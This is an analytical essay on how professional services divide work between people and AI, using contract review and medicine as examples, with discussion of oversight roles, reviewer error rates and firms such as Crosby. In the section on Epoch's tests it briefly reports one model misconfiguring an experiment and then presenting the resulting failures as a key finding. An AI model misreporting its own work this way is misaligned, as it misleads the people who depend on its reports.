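# Human-in-the-loop versus AI-native service delivery: where human judgement adds quality and where it becomes a bottleneck

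## Four ways to divide professional work between people and AI

Clients buy professional services, such as law, medicine, accounting and consulting, because they cannot do the work themselves, and they often cannot tell whether it was done well. Traditionally, a qualified person does the work or approves what a junior has done. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce much of the same material, including contract edits, summaries of records and first drafts of reports. A firm that uses them has to decide how much of the job to hand over and what the qualified person should still do.

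Sales contract review is a useful example because it is routine, common and occasionally expensive to get wrong. Suppose a software company sends a contract to a large customer, who returns it with changes. Someone acting for the seller compares the text with the seller's playbook, a written list of the terms it prefers, tolerates and refuses, and marks up the document in reply. The two sides exchange these marked-up drafts, called redlines, until they sign. If the customer has added a clause that makes the seller liable for any loss, however large, who notices it and when depends on how the firm has arranged the work.

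### One contract, four arrangements

In an AI-assisted service, a lawyer does the review and uses AI as a tool. She may ask it to summarise the customer's changes or suggest wording, but she reads the contract herself. If the AI overlooks the liability clause, she has a fair chance of catching it before anything goes back to the customer. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) describes Three Points Law, a small firm of senior lawyers that works this way. Its co-founder Simon Leaf estimates that the tools get a job 65–75% of the way to finished. The lawyers supply the rest, much of which is knowledge of the client.

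Under full review, AI drafts the whole redline and a qualified person must approve it before it takes effect. The lawyer still decides, but she starts from a document that already looks finished. At Norm Law, as Wooff describes it, a client's email goes straight to an AI agent, which does the assignment; a senior associate then reviews or improves the result, and a partner is ultimately responsible. Nothing leaves the firm without a licensed attorney's sign-off, according to the American Arbitration Association's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*. Carta similarly says that attorneys check every AI draft of a confidentiality agreement against the client's playbook. These are the firms' own descriptions, and they don't cover how long or how closely the attorney reads.

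Sampled review means that people check only a chosen or random share of the output. If a lawyer reads one contract in ten, the other nine in effect rely on the AI alone, and an error in those may stay hidden until a dispute reveals it. If the lawyer reads the contracts after release, any error she finds has already reached the customer. Philip Young, co-founder of Garfield, an English firm that pursues small debts, told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he was checking every document at launch and would move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident of the quality.

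Universities have tried sampling too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months while an AI learning assistant helped 159 statistics students. Their job included commenting on at least five logged conversations a week. The lecturer used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once during the study, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

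With autonomous delivery, the AI's redline or approval takes effect without anyone looking at that contract, within limits that people have set, such as only handling contracts below a certain value whose terms all match the playbook. If the AI misses the liability clause, the first person to see it may be the seller's finance director, after a loss.

This last arrangement already exists. In November 2026, Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, a guide to 49 contract tools, reported that AI platforms could produce redlines from a playbook in minutes, extract key terms from thousands of documents at once and approve compliant agreements without human involvement. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that AI agents, software that plans and carries out a task over several steps, also negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. Case studies in IMDA's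 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describe other agents that write, test and deploy software or run a monthly payroll. Most of the argument is about what firms should let agents do unwatched, which is a separate question from what agents can do.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who decides | Who sees an error, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
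| AI-assisted service | A lawyer, using AI | The lawyer | The lawyer, while doing the work |
| Full review | AI | A lawyer, for every contract | The lawyer, before release |
| Sampled review | AI | AI for most contracts; a lawyer for any she must clear before release | A lawyer for the sample, before or after release; for the rest, the client or the other side, later |
| Autonomous delivery | AI | AI, within limits people set | The client, the other side or a monitoring team, usually after release |

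A firm can use several of these arrangements at once. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, by default reads files without asking but needs a person's permission to edit them or run commands. IMDA, which describes that case, has its own four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. Those levels overlap with the four arrangements, but they depend mainly on how many steps within a job need approval, whereas the arrangements depend on who does the job and which finished results a person must see.

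### In the loop and on the loop

People usually describe these choices with the phrase "human in the loop", which they use loosely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* applies it to everything from trivial monitoring to close interaction between person and machine, and finds that safety and legal status vary greatly across that range. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) summarises the usual scheme. A person in the loop influences every decision the system makes, while a person on the loop supervises and steps in when needed. A person out of the loop has no part in the decision, as in collision detection, where people react too slowly.

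"Over the loop" is more ambiguous. The 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, treats it as another name for "on the loop". DPEX Network's *Part I* uses it more broadly, for the governance of the whole system. "On the loop" is the safer term for someone who watches a running process.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a causal test of whether the process would still produce a result if a given person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and they compare her contribution to a gate. If it would, but she could stop or change the result, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if a human approves" one step away from "the computer acts unless a human vetoes in time", but Baum and Laux argue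 that the human's role changes in kind between them. In the contract example, if the lawyer is off sick, the redline is held up under "send when the lawyer approves" but goes out, including the liability clause, under "send at five o'clock unless the lawyer objects".

By this causal test, AI-assisted service and full review both put the lawyer in the loop, because the work cannot go out without her sign-off, however routine that becomes. Under sampled review, she is in the loop for any contract that cannot leave until she has read it, and on the loop at most for those that go out unread. The test shows whether a person's act is necessary but does not measure that person's competence. With Garfield, for example, the user must approve each step, so a person is in the loop throughout, but that person is a creditor chasing a debt and may know no law.

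Baum and Laux classify the role of a person on the loop by its timing. The role is synchronous if she can still act before a result takes effect, even if she reads a whole batch the next morning. It is asynchronous if she audits finished decisions and can only improve later ones, as the tutors did. It is anticipatory if she sets and revises the limits within which the system may act. One of IMDA's case studies comes close to the anticipatory role. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll, and before each monthly run the human resources director specifies which records the agent may use, what expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer.

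An approval gate does not guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux count a person as an overseer only if she is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so that she substantially reduces the risk. A lawyer who approves every redline without reading it is in the loop but does not oversee the system, and a well-equipped supervisor on the loop may protect the client better. Baum and Laux also argue that clinicians who work for a long time with a system that warns of deteriorating patients can start to assess danger by the system's criteria, which leaves them with less independent judgement for checking it. Both arguments are conceptual, and experiments are needed to show how often real reviewers fail in these ways.

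### What "AI-native" means

In an AI-native service, AI produces the work by default and people check it, correct it or handle the exceptions. Firms often use the label more broadly. In Stanford Law School's podcast interview *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*, Ryan Daniels, who runs the AI-native law firm Crosby, defined it by a corporate structure that can take outside investment, pricing that rewards productivity, and technology that records lawyers' decisions for agents to reuse. Under his definition, lawyers may do most of the work or only a small part of it. Law360's *Legal Ops Teams Grapple With Slew Of 'AI Native' Firms* describes the label as good for a firm's image and its meaning as still evolving.

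A client can learn little from the label "AI-native" about who will read a contract. Wooff's guide to AI-native firms includes both Garfield, where users deal with software and a lawyer supervises, and Pierson Ferdinand, where partners do all the work with AI's help. Pierson Ferdinand opened in 2024 with 130 lawyers and no associates. Covenant, which serves private investors, falls between the two. Its software checks each investment document against about 150 questions, and lawyers can open the document when the AI flags an issue. In *Rise of the machines* (Cox, 2026), James Sutton, the founder of Carta Law, predicts that AI-native firms could make up 75% of the legal market within three years. He has a stake in that forecast, and even if it came true, it would not show how much human review those firms did.

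### Measuring the reviewer

Comparing the arrangements requires knowing how reviewers affect the quality of the work, as well as how many people are involved. Three rates describe a reviewer's effect. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that she recognises as wrong. The repair rate is the share of those recognised errors that she corrects properly. The false-correction rate is the share of correct outputs that she changes into wrong ones.

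In an invented case, AI drafts 1,000 redlines and gets 100 wrong. The lawyer reviewing them catches 80 of the 100 (a catch rate of 80%) and properly fixes 60 of those 80 (a repair rate of 75%). She also spoils 9 of the 900 good redlines (a false-correction rate of 1%). The client ends up with 49 bad redlines: 20 she missed, 20 she caught but did not fix properly, and 9 she spoiled.

Firms rarely know these rates, because they would first have to know which outputs were wrong. That can be hard to settle even in law, where senior lawyers often disagree about what a good contract review looks like. Firms can more easily log what reviewers do. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, and warns that few overrides or very quick responses may be signs of rubber-stamping.

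Low override rates may also be a sign of a good AI. If the lawyer in the example changes everything she thinks is wrong, she overrides 89 redlines in 1,000. If a better system errs only 10 times in 1,000, and her catch and false-correction rates stay the same, she overrides about 18. She looks lazier in the log even though she is just as careful. A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers are any good has to test them on cases where it already knows the answer.

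Turnaround time runs from the client's request to a usable result, including the hours a finished draft waits for someone to open it. Severity of harm is how much damage an error does if nobody catches it. The catch rate counts a misspelt address and an unlimited liability clause as one error each, although only the second could bankrupt the company. Under PDPC's framework, organisations should weigh the severity of harm together with its probability, and whether the harm can be undone may also matter.

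Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers a reviewer's catch rate. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), links this bias to systems that have "performed reliably in the past". Thomson Reuters describes how it might arise in a busy AI-native firm, where a junior lawyer reads quickly, trusts a draft that looks complete and gets no signal that something important is missing. The opposite habit, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to override a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, which raises the false-correction rate.

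### Three views

There are three main views about which arrangement should be the norm. The first is that professionals should keep doing the work, with AI as a tool, because they develop judgement about a client's case by working through it, and someone who only reads finished drafts will miss what the drafts leave out. The second is that AI should produce the work and professionals should check it, so that they spend their time where their expertise counts. The third is that professionals should stop routinely approving work wherever AI has proved good enough, because a check that rarely finds anything costs money, delays the client and can make the work worse.

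Much of this disagreement is about facts. If reviewers catch most serious errors and introduce few of their own, full review may well be worth the wait. If they miss most serious errors, approval offers reassurance but little protection, and the case for sampling or autonomous delivery is stronger. That case depends on a reliable way to tell in advance which contracts or patients need a person, and it weakens if the AI is confidently wrong about the hard ones. A particular concern for the second view is that people who stop doing a task may, over time, lose the skill they need to check it. Delay can also do harm, and how much depends on whether the client is waiting for a signature or for medicine.

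Even if better measurement showed that contracts no lawyer had reviewed were less likely to contain mistakes than those a lawyer had approved, someone would still have to answer to the client for any mistakes.

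## The case for keeping the professional in charge of the work

Doctors' organisations make this case most formally. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", as Lubell (2025) does in *AMA CEO*, an article for its news service. The phrase implies that the physician does the work and the software helps. In August 2026 AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. According to AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, they first brought together leaders from medicine, government, technology and the patient community. AMA names five "enduring responsibilities": preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The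 framework is not meant to protect every task that physicians do now, which leaves room for AI to take over much of the work, provided a physician stays at the centre of the patient's care.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop". He was responding to a JAMA essay predicting that AI alone will outperform doctors at many cognitive tasks, and he asked: "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" He has a point that such comparisons leave out a lot, though a patient with chest pain may care more about getting a correct diagnosis than about whether producing it counts as medicine. According to Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, AMA and the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, both hold that AI must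 remain in a "supportive role".

Robert Wachter, a physician and writer, concedes more to AI than either body. In *'We Can't Afford All These Humans'*, Walker and Gorenstein (2026) describe him as cautiously optimistic that it will bring a golden age of medicine. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) argues that the JAMA essay gives too little weight to what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and to the chance that patients will go on valuing those things. If he is right, the best care available is a physician with good AI, because the patient gets both the software's accuracy and the physician's other work. That care is also likely to be the most expensive. In *AI and healthcare*, Sandle (2026) addresses the concern that AI alone will become "economy class" medicine, and suggests asking instead whether AI can bring good medical expertise to more people.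 For someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative to AI alone may be no care at all.

In the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, Solon and McBurney report on interviews with senior managers and partners at 11 professional service firms. Many interviewees described a 20-60-20 rule, under which people do the first 20% of a task, AI does the middle 60% and people do the last 20%. The human share is mostly deciding what to ask the AI and then judging its output. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but if they were exact and AI did its share instantly, people would still have 40% of the work to do, so a job could go at most two and a half times as fast.

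Several interviewees argued that software companies would already have made their firms obsolete if clients did not need human judgement. The firms' survival is weak evidence of that need, since licensing rules and habit also protect them, and AI-native competitors are only now opening. The interviewees also have a financial interest in believing that human judgement matters, because they said they could not justify high fees for advice that came mostly from AI. They acknowledged that under the 20-60-20 split, senior partners now use AI for work they once gave to juniors, so juniors get fewer chances to learn from experience the judgement that the last 20% requires.

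### What the professional brings

"Judgement" covers several things here, some much easier to replace than others. The simplest is knowledge of facts that nobody has given the AI. In the earlier example, a customer returns a sales contract with unlimited liability added, and the playbook rule is to refuse. But the seller's lawyer may know that the chief executive half-promised the clause on the phone, or that the seller will run out of cash if the deal slips to next quarter, and neither fact is in any document.

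Someone also has to work out what the problem is. A client who asks for a softer liability clause may need more insurance instead. Doctors use the term "problem representation" for a similar step, in which they condense a messy history and many test results into a short statement of what needs explaining. Exam writers have usually done most of this step already, which is one reason to interpret AI's exam scores cautiously.

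The client's values matter too. A singer and a retired accountant with the same throat tumour might sensibly choose different treatments, even with identical odds. A doctor who knows the patient can help her see which risk she minds more, and the AMA's framework puts such shared decision-making at the centre of medicine.

Negotiation and reassurance depend on the other person as much as on the adviser. A customer's lawyer may give way on liability because she has dealt with the seller's lawyer for ten years and believes him when he says the seller's board won't sign. A frightened patient may want to hear the plan from someone who has sat with other frightened patients. Many of the firms that Solon and McBurney describe expect human connection to become more valuable as AI-generated material floods the internet. One global firm compared this to the renewed demand for personal contact after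 the Covid-19 pandemic. These forecasts may be right, although they come from people who sell their time and so have an interest in believing them.

Finally, a professional may notice when a case falls outside the rules. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant at Optum Advisory and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, recalls in Advisory Board that more than once a patient's coma score, scans and other data showed no change, but something seemed wrong to her. She acted, and she believes each outcome would have been different if she had relied on the data alone. Her account illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it, because she doesn't count the times when a similar feeling led nowhere. She also compares her judgement with the data as the staff read it, and an AI might have drawn more from the same data.

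### Testing AI on real work

If professionals add something that AI lacks, AI working alone should fall short of their standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model received about the same context as a new hire and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

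Epoch scored the models' work against the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning the task would be fine to automate. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean AI is two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone, because the models may have scored their points on the easier items. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task.

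The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Defenders of AI-assisted service have this kind of failure in mind, where the model does not catch its own error and misframes the results. Someone who read only the finished report could easily have missed the error.

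In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on newer models in November. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a firm can't tell from benchmark results how much human work a model will need. Two Claude models, however, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes it less likely that AI can take over the last 20% as well.

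Epoch's results come from one organisation and cover research reports, which are quite different from contracts or prescriptions. The results are still good evidence that AI alone does not yet match competent staff at this kind of research work. But they don't show whether a professional should do the job with AI's help or fix a draft written by AI, since either would add the missing judgement.

### Getting easy things right every time

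Professionals also do similar tasks repeatedly. A lawyer may review hundreds of similar contracts a year, so her firm needs to know how often AI gets such work right every time, as well as how often it succeeds once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools such as web search.

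They used those runs to calculate the chance that a single answer is right. They also calculated a much stricter figure, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
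| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Some drop is inevitable because small error rates compound. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.8% chance of answering correctly on one attempt, so if its mistakes were random, it would get 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its mistakes cluster on a few questions, which it tends to get wrong every time. Giving it four attempts at a question raises its chance of at least one right answer only to 97.9%. A firm that checks such a model's work by running it again will therefore mostly get the same mistakes, and needs a different kind of reviewer to find them.

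In a comparison by Kelly and colleagues, the types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they could easily count objects and read text in images, which were hard for the models. This is some of the best support for combining people and models, though it doesn't show that a person would spot the AI's mistakes when reading its finished work.

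Two other findings bear on whether AI can tell when a case is unusual. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four similar ones, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on every run. A firm that tests its AI on three contracts therefore learns less than it might think about a similar fourth. And in 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a detail that the researchers had changed, so it solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A lawyer would worry about AI missing one altered word in a standard clause in the same way. But people also make this mistake. Three of the four people who tried one question about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

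The exam does not show that people are more reliable overall. The researchers dropped any original question that fewer than three of four people solved, and individual people still got only 90.8% of the remaining answers right. Among the models in the table, only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did worse. The researchers did not ask people to answer 16 times, but someone with 90.8% accuracy whose errors were random would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five. The researchers also picked questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. These results are therefore less of a concern for a firm that works mostly with text than for one that works from photographs or plans.

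### Which arguments would survive a better AI

The main counterargument is that the gaps are closing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure how long a task can be, in skilled-human time, for a model to complete it with a 50% success rate. On mostly software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Clients would expect a far higher success rate, but other measures are rising too. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects, such as architecture and data analysis, that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Consistency is also improving. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor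 scored 73.7%.

Progress also differs by task. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as AI reaches the standard each one requires. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (false statements that models make up). The coffee mugs suggest that simple errors persist, at least with images. But if he is right about hallucinations, the firms in the ACCA interviews will need a better reason for keeping people at the start and end of the task.

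The argument that professionals are needed to frame the problem will probably be the first to stop being true. Wachter himself expects AI to learn to turn a messy case into an accurate problem representation. People should also lose some of their advantage in noticing exceptions as AI improves, although they may remain useful for as long as their mistakes differ from the AI's.

AI lacks some facts partly because it doesn't have access to them. The firms in the ACCA interviews already get better drafts when they have the AI consult their own documents. The models Epoch tested had the context a new hire would have and still fell short, so access is not the only problem today. If AI became much more accurate, the only facts that still required a person would be those that nobody writes down or that a client tells only to someone she trusts.

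Greater AI accuracy does less to weaken the argument from values. Even if an AI could estimate the singer's risk of losing her voice better than any surgeon, the choice would still be hers. But this is a reason to keep the patient in charge more than the doctor, because she could make that choice after talking to the AI. In negotiation, AI agents already close deals with suppliers, so the lasting reasons to involve a person are long relationships and counterparties who insist on dealing with one.

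Reassurance depends on what patients and clients want, which accuracy scores don't measure. Wachter accepts that reasonable people can disagree about how large this part of medicine is and how long it will last. A professional's legal duties may also remain even if AI becomes more accurate. But none of these more durable arguments requires the professional to do the underlying work. A lawyer can still maintain her relationship with the other side after AI has written the redline, and a doctor can still sit with a frightened patient after AI has worked out the diagnosis.

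## The case for AI doing the work and professionals checking it

If a lawyer's lasting value lies in her judgement and relationships, a firm wastes much of her day by having her draft. It would do better to have her check work that AI produces.

One advantage is that an expert can serve more clients by checking drafts than by writing them, including some who now go without expert help. In an interview with Stanford Law School, Ryan Daniels of the law firm Crosby said that more companies than he had expected can't afford decent help with commercial contracts and probably accept terms they shouldn't.

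The other argument is that a firm can build a lawyer's correction into its AI and apply it to every later contract. When a partner corrects a junior's redline, only that junior learns from it, and she may leave next year. In *Deal Velocity, Not Billable Hours*, a podcast from Crosby investor Sequoia Capital, Daniels compared the ordinary law firm to a teaching hospital, where people learn through repetition and get little practice at explaining. Crosby wants its lawyers to explain what they know so that its AI agents can use it.

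Crosby's founders have described this way of working in detail. Nearly all the figures come from them or their investors, who gain if the firm looks good.

### How a contract moves through Crosby

Daniels, a lawyer, and John Sarihan, an engineer, founded Crosby in New York in 2024. Many of its clients are fast-growing technology companies that want their sales contracts signed quickly. A client sends a contract over Slack, and Crosby's software works out what it is, how urgent it is and which lawyer should handle it, according to Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster*. Bain Capital Ventures, another investor, says in *Crosby Is Building the Agentic Law Firm of the Future* that agents then do the first pass and a senior lawyer reviews the result and signs off, which amounts to full review.

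Forbes' *Why This AI Law Firm Is Ditching The Billable Hour* (2026) describes the work of Ross Weiser, a lawyer at the AI firm who used to work at the long-established firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He reads the agents' markups, deals with legal nuances they missed and checks that they haven't invented anything. Unlike a lawyer doing ordinary full review, he then works with AI researchers, suggesting changes to the prompts (the agents' written instructions) and explaining why one answer is legally better than another.

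Software that captures such decisions costs money long before it pays off. Daniels argues that traditional partnerships are badly placed to build it because they can't sell shares to outsiders, so he set up a corporation that can. Crosby has raised about $85 million, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle The Warm Body of Weil Gotshal* (2026). But the structure may confuse clients. Shruti Gurudanti, a lawyer at Rose Law Group, said in response to Bort's *With Crosby’s launch of a new kind of AI-powered law firm* that when the law firm and the technology platform are separate entities, clients should ask which one represents them.

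Firms like Crosby value records of past legal decisions. In autumn 2026, Crosby bid for the brand and some internal data of Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue. Weil's partners voted in November to dissolve it. Another AI-native firm, Vetta, wants Weil's precedents and negotiating playbooks. LawFuel warns that client confidentiality and legal privilege could severely limit what the buyers can use. Finished contracts also rarely record why the lawyers agreed to the terms. Weiser supplies such reasons when he explains his corrections.

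### One price per deal

A law firm that charges by the hour earns less from a contract if it finishes sooner. Crosby doesn't bill by the hour, and in the Sequoia Capital podcast Daniels described a price per document. By the time he spoke to Stanford Law School, the firm charged once per deal, however many rounds the negotiation took. He reasoned that a fee for every round would reward Crosby for being stubborn. The firm lost a lot of money before it got the price right, because it has to predict the number of rounds at the start.

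Suppose Crosby charges $1,000 for a deal and spends $200 of lawyers' time on each turn (these figures are invented). It keeps $600 if the deal closes in two turns and nothing if it takes five. Crosby therefore has good reason to improve its AI, explain its edits so that the other side accepts them, and drop arguments that don't matter. A client waiting for revenue wants the same things.

But Crosby also saves $200 when it concedes a point that does matter. If the customer insists on unlimited liability, another round of negotiation costs the firm money, while the client bears the loss if the clause ever takes effect. Daniels says that Crosby can sometimes predict that accepting one term and contesting three others will save a turn, and so a week. That may be excellent advice, but the client will struggle to tell whether a concession is wise or just convenient for Crosby. Daniels himself calls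 legal work a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose quality a buyer can't judge without an expert.

The person who sends the contract may not be looking for bad terms either. Upstarts Media quotes Grace Kneapler, who has no legal background and works on sales at Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. She values quick responses because "time kills all deals".

Daniels says Crosby carries malpractice insurance and takes liability for its work, which gives it some reason to hold out for better terms. But a bad liability clause may take years to cause a loss, if it ever does, while the firm saves immediately by skipping a round of negotiation.

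### Counting review minutes

To see whether its AI is taking over work, Crosby tracks how many minutes its lawyers spend on similar tasks, and the whole company looks at the number every week. Daniels explains that revenue per lawyer wouldn't work as a measure, because the firm could raise it just by charging more. Three times a week, a group of engineers, researchers and lawyers also goes through any review that took more than about two hours, to work out whether the cause was a technical problem or how the lawyer used the software.

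Those meetings are probably one of the better parts of the system. A very long review suggests that the AI got something badly wrong or that the contract was unlike earlier ones, and the people who can change the software attend the meetings.

The drive to cut minutes also did some damage. Crosby hired operations staff from companies such as Amazon and DoorDash and treated contract review as a logistics problem, with lawyers as one of the inputs. Daniels says the lawyers' job increasingly became tweaking the AI's reviews while the firm pushed them to go faster, and that they came to feel they worked for the agents. He says the company recognised the problem "probably a little too late".

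The changes it made were small. Contracts used to arrive unless a lawyer marked herself as offline. Now she is unavailable by default and asks for the next contract when she is ready. She can also tell the agent assigning the work that a certain kind of task would suit a colleague better. Engineers redline contracts once a week to learn what the job is like. Daniels says feeling in control makes a real difference to the lawyers. He offers no evidence that it improves the contracts, although a lawyer who can finish thinking about a hard clause before the next contract arrives seems more likely to get it right.

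Even if the lawyers are happy, a fall in review minutes is hard to interpret. The drafts may need less correction, or the contracts may have become easier. Daniels estimates that a master services agreement, the main contract between a supplier and a business customer, runs to 15 pages and is perhaps 80 times as complex as a two-page confidentiality agreement. A modest change in the mix of contracts could hide or exaggerate any real gain. Crosby tries to compare similar contracts, but Daniels concedes that this is hard.

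Review time also falls when lawyers read less carefully. The meetings on long reviews won't reveal this, because they don't cover a lawyer who approves the unlimited liability clause after four minutes. A firm worried about shallow checking would also examine some of its fastest reviews. It would report review time alongside the lawyers' catch rate on contracts with known errors, so that nobody could improve one at the expense of the other without it showing.

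### Correcting the draft and correcting the system

Supporters of this model can reply that review time may safely fall if each correction improves later drafts. Reviewers who only inspect drafts have to do the same work on the thousandth contract as on the first. They may avoid repeating a correction if they also find out why the AI made the mistake and get someone to fix the cause.

A scientific literature review provides an unusually well-documented example. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus to extract evidence from 577 papers about the heat that human activity releases in cities. For each paper, Claude filled in separate sections on how much heat there was, how far it raised temperatures and whether the warming fed back on itself, for instance through more air conditioning. A researcher saw this evidence beside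 the full paper and could endorse, modify or reject each section. Of the 959 decisions recorded, 627 (65%) were to modify or reject.

The team used these problems to change the instructions rather than just repairing those sections. One reviewer noticed that Claude had recorded a temperature effect for waste heat in some papers that had measured only the warming from urban growth as a whole. The team wrote criteria for telling the two apart and added them to the prompt for later extraction runs. Reviewers also found that the form didn't distinguish a paper's own estimate of heat from one it had cited, so the team added a required field. When people checked a small subset of papers, they found that the prompt counted too many as evidence of feedback. The team rewrote the prompt and ran the affected papers again.

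The team kept every version of the prompts and every result, so it could trace bad results to their causes, including people's mistakes. The most consequential hidden error was a summary statistic that a person had miscalculated, and it went unnoticed for months.

The 65% figure isn't an error rate for Claude, because the researchers' idea of valid evidence changed as they worked, and some of the sections they altered may have been acceptable under the earlier criteria. It also doesn't show how much the new instructions helped. Measuring that would require comparing the rate of corrections on fresh papers before and after each change. The team still had to put 129 candidate temperature values through three more rounds of checks, two of them by people, and ended up with 79 estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that findings from one team working on one topic may not apply to other settings.

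Whether clients benefit from this kind of feedback depends on which errors the reviewers miss. In the earlier example, 1,000 AI redlines contain 100 errors, and the lawyer catches 80. Assuming she fixes those correctly, 20 errors reach clients. If the firm uses her corrections to halve the AI's errors, and she misses errors at random, perhaps because she is tired, about 10 will reach clients instead.

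But suppose she always misses the same kinds of error because she doesn't know to look for them. Her corrections can teach the AI only about the 80 she sees. If the firm halves those 80, 60 errors remain and she catches 40. She has less to correct and her reviews go faster, but clients still receive 20 bad contracts. Her catch rate has fallen from 80% to 67%, although she is just as careful as before.

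The firm could make this worse by treating every approved draft as an example of good work, which would teach the AI to repeat the 20 mistakes its reviewers missed. To find those mistakes, the firm needs information from outside the review, such as disputes over old contracts or a second reading by a lawyer with different experience. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers miss in practice, but the arithmetic shows that a firm can cut its review time sharply without making its service any safer.

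### What counts as a good contract

Daniels says that in almost 30,000 deals, he has never seen one close without human judgement. In many of them, that judgement went against the playbook or any rule the firm had written in advance. Sometimes a lawyer phoned the other side or did something nobody expected. Crosby has tried to teach its agents to do the same, but Daniels thinks something is still missing.

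The first part of this claim is weaker evidence than it seems. Crosby has a lawyer check the agents' work, so a deal is unlikely to close without one, and nobody knows how many deals would have gone just as well if the lawyer had approved the draft unread. Crosby's failure to automate these decisions is better evidence, because the firm has a strong financial reason to automate them. But this evidence doesn't fit well with the idea of professionals as checkers, because a lawyer who phones the other side to break a deadlock is doing part of the job herself. A firm that hired her only to check drafts might not give her time for the call.

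Crosby would need an agreed measure of quality to show that the lawyers' changes improve contracts. Daniels says that lawyers disagree more about what counts as quality as they become more senior, and that the problem "terrifies" him because AI is hard to improve when nobody can define good work. Similarly, Li and colleagues' extraction of feedback evidence went poorly until they settled what counted as evidence. They concluded that people should delegate only tasks whose results they know how to judge.

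Sarihan suggests training the AI to match one lawyer, since one lawyer's judgements are at least consistent with each other. That gives the engineers a clear target, but a firm that scores its AI by agreement with one lawyer will count that lawyer's mistakes as correct answers.

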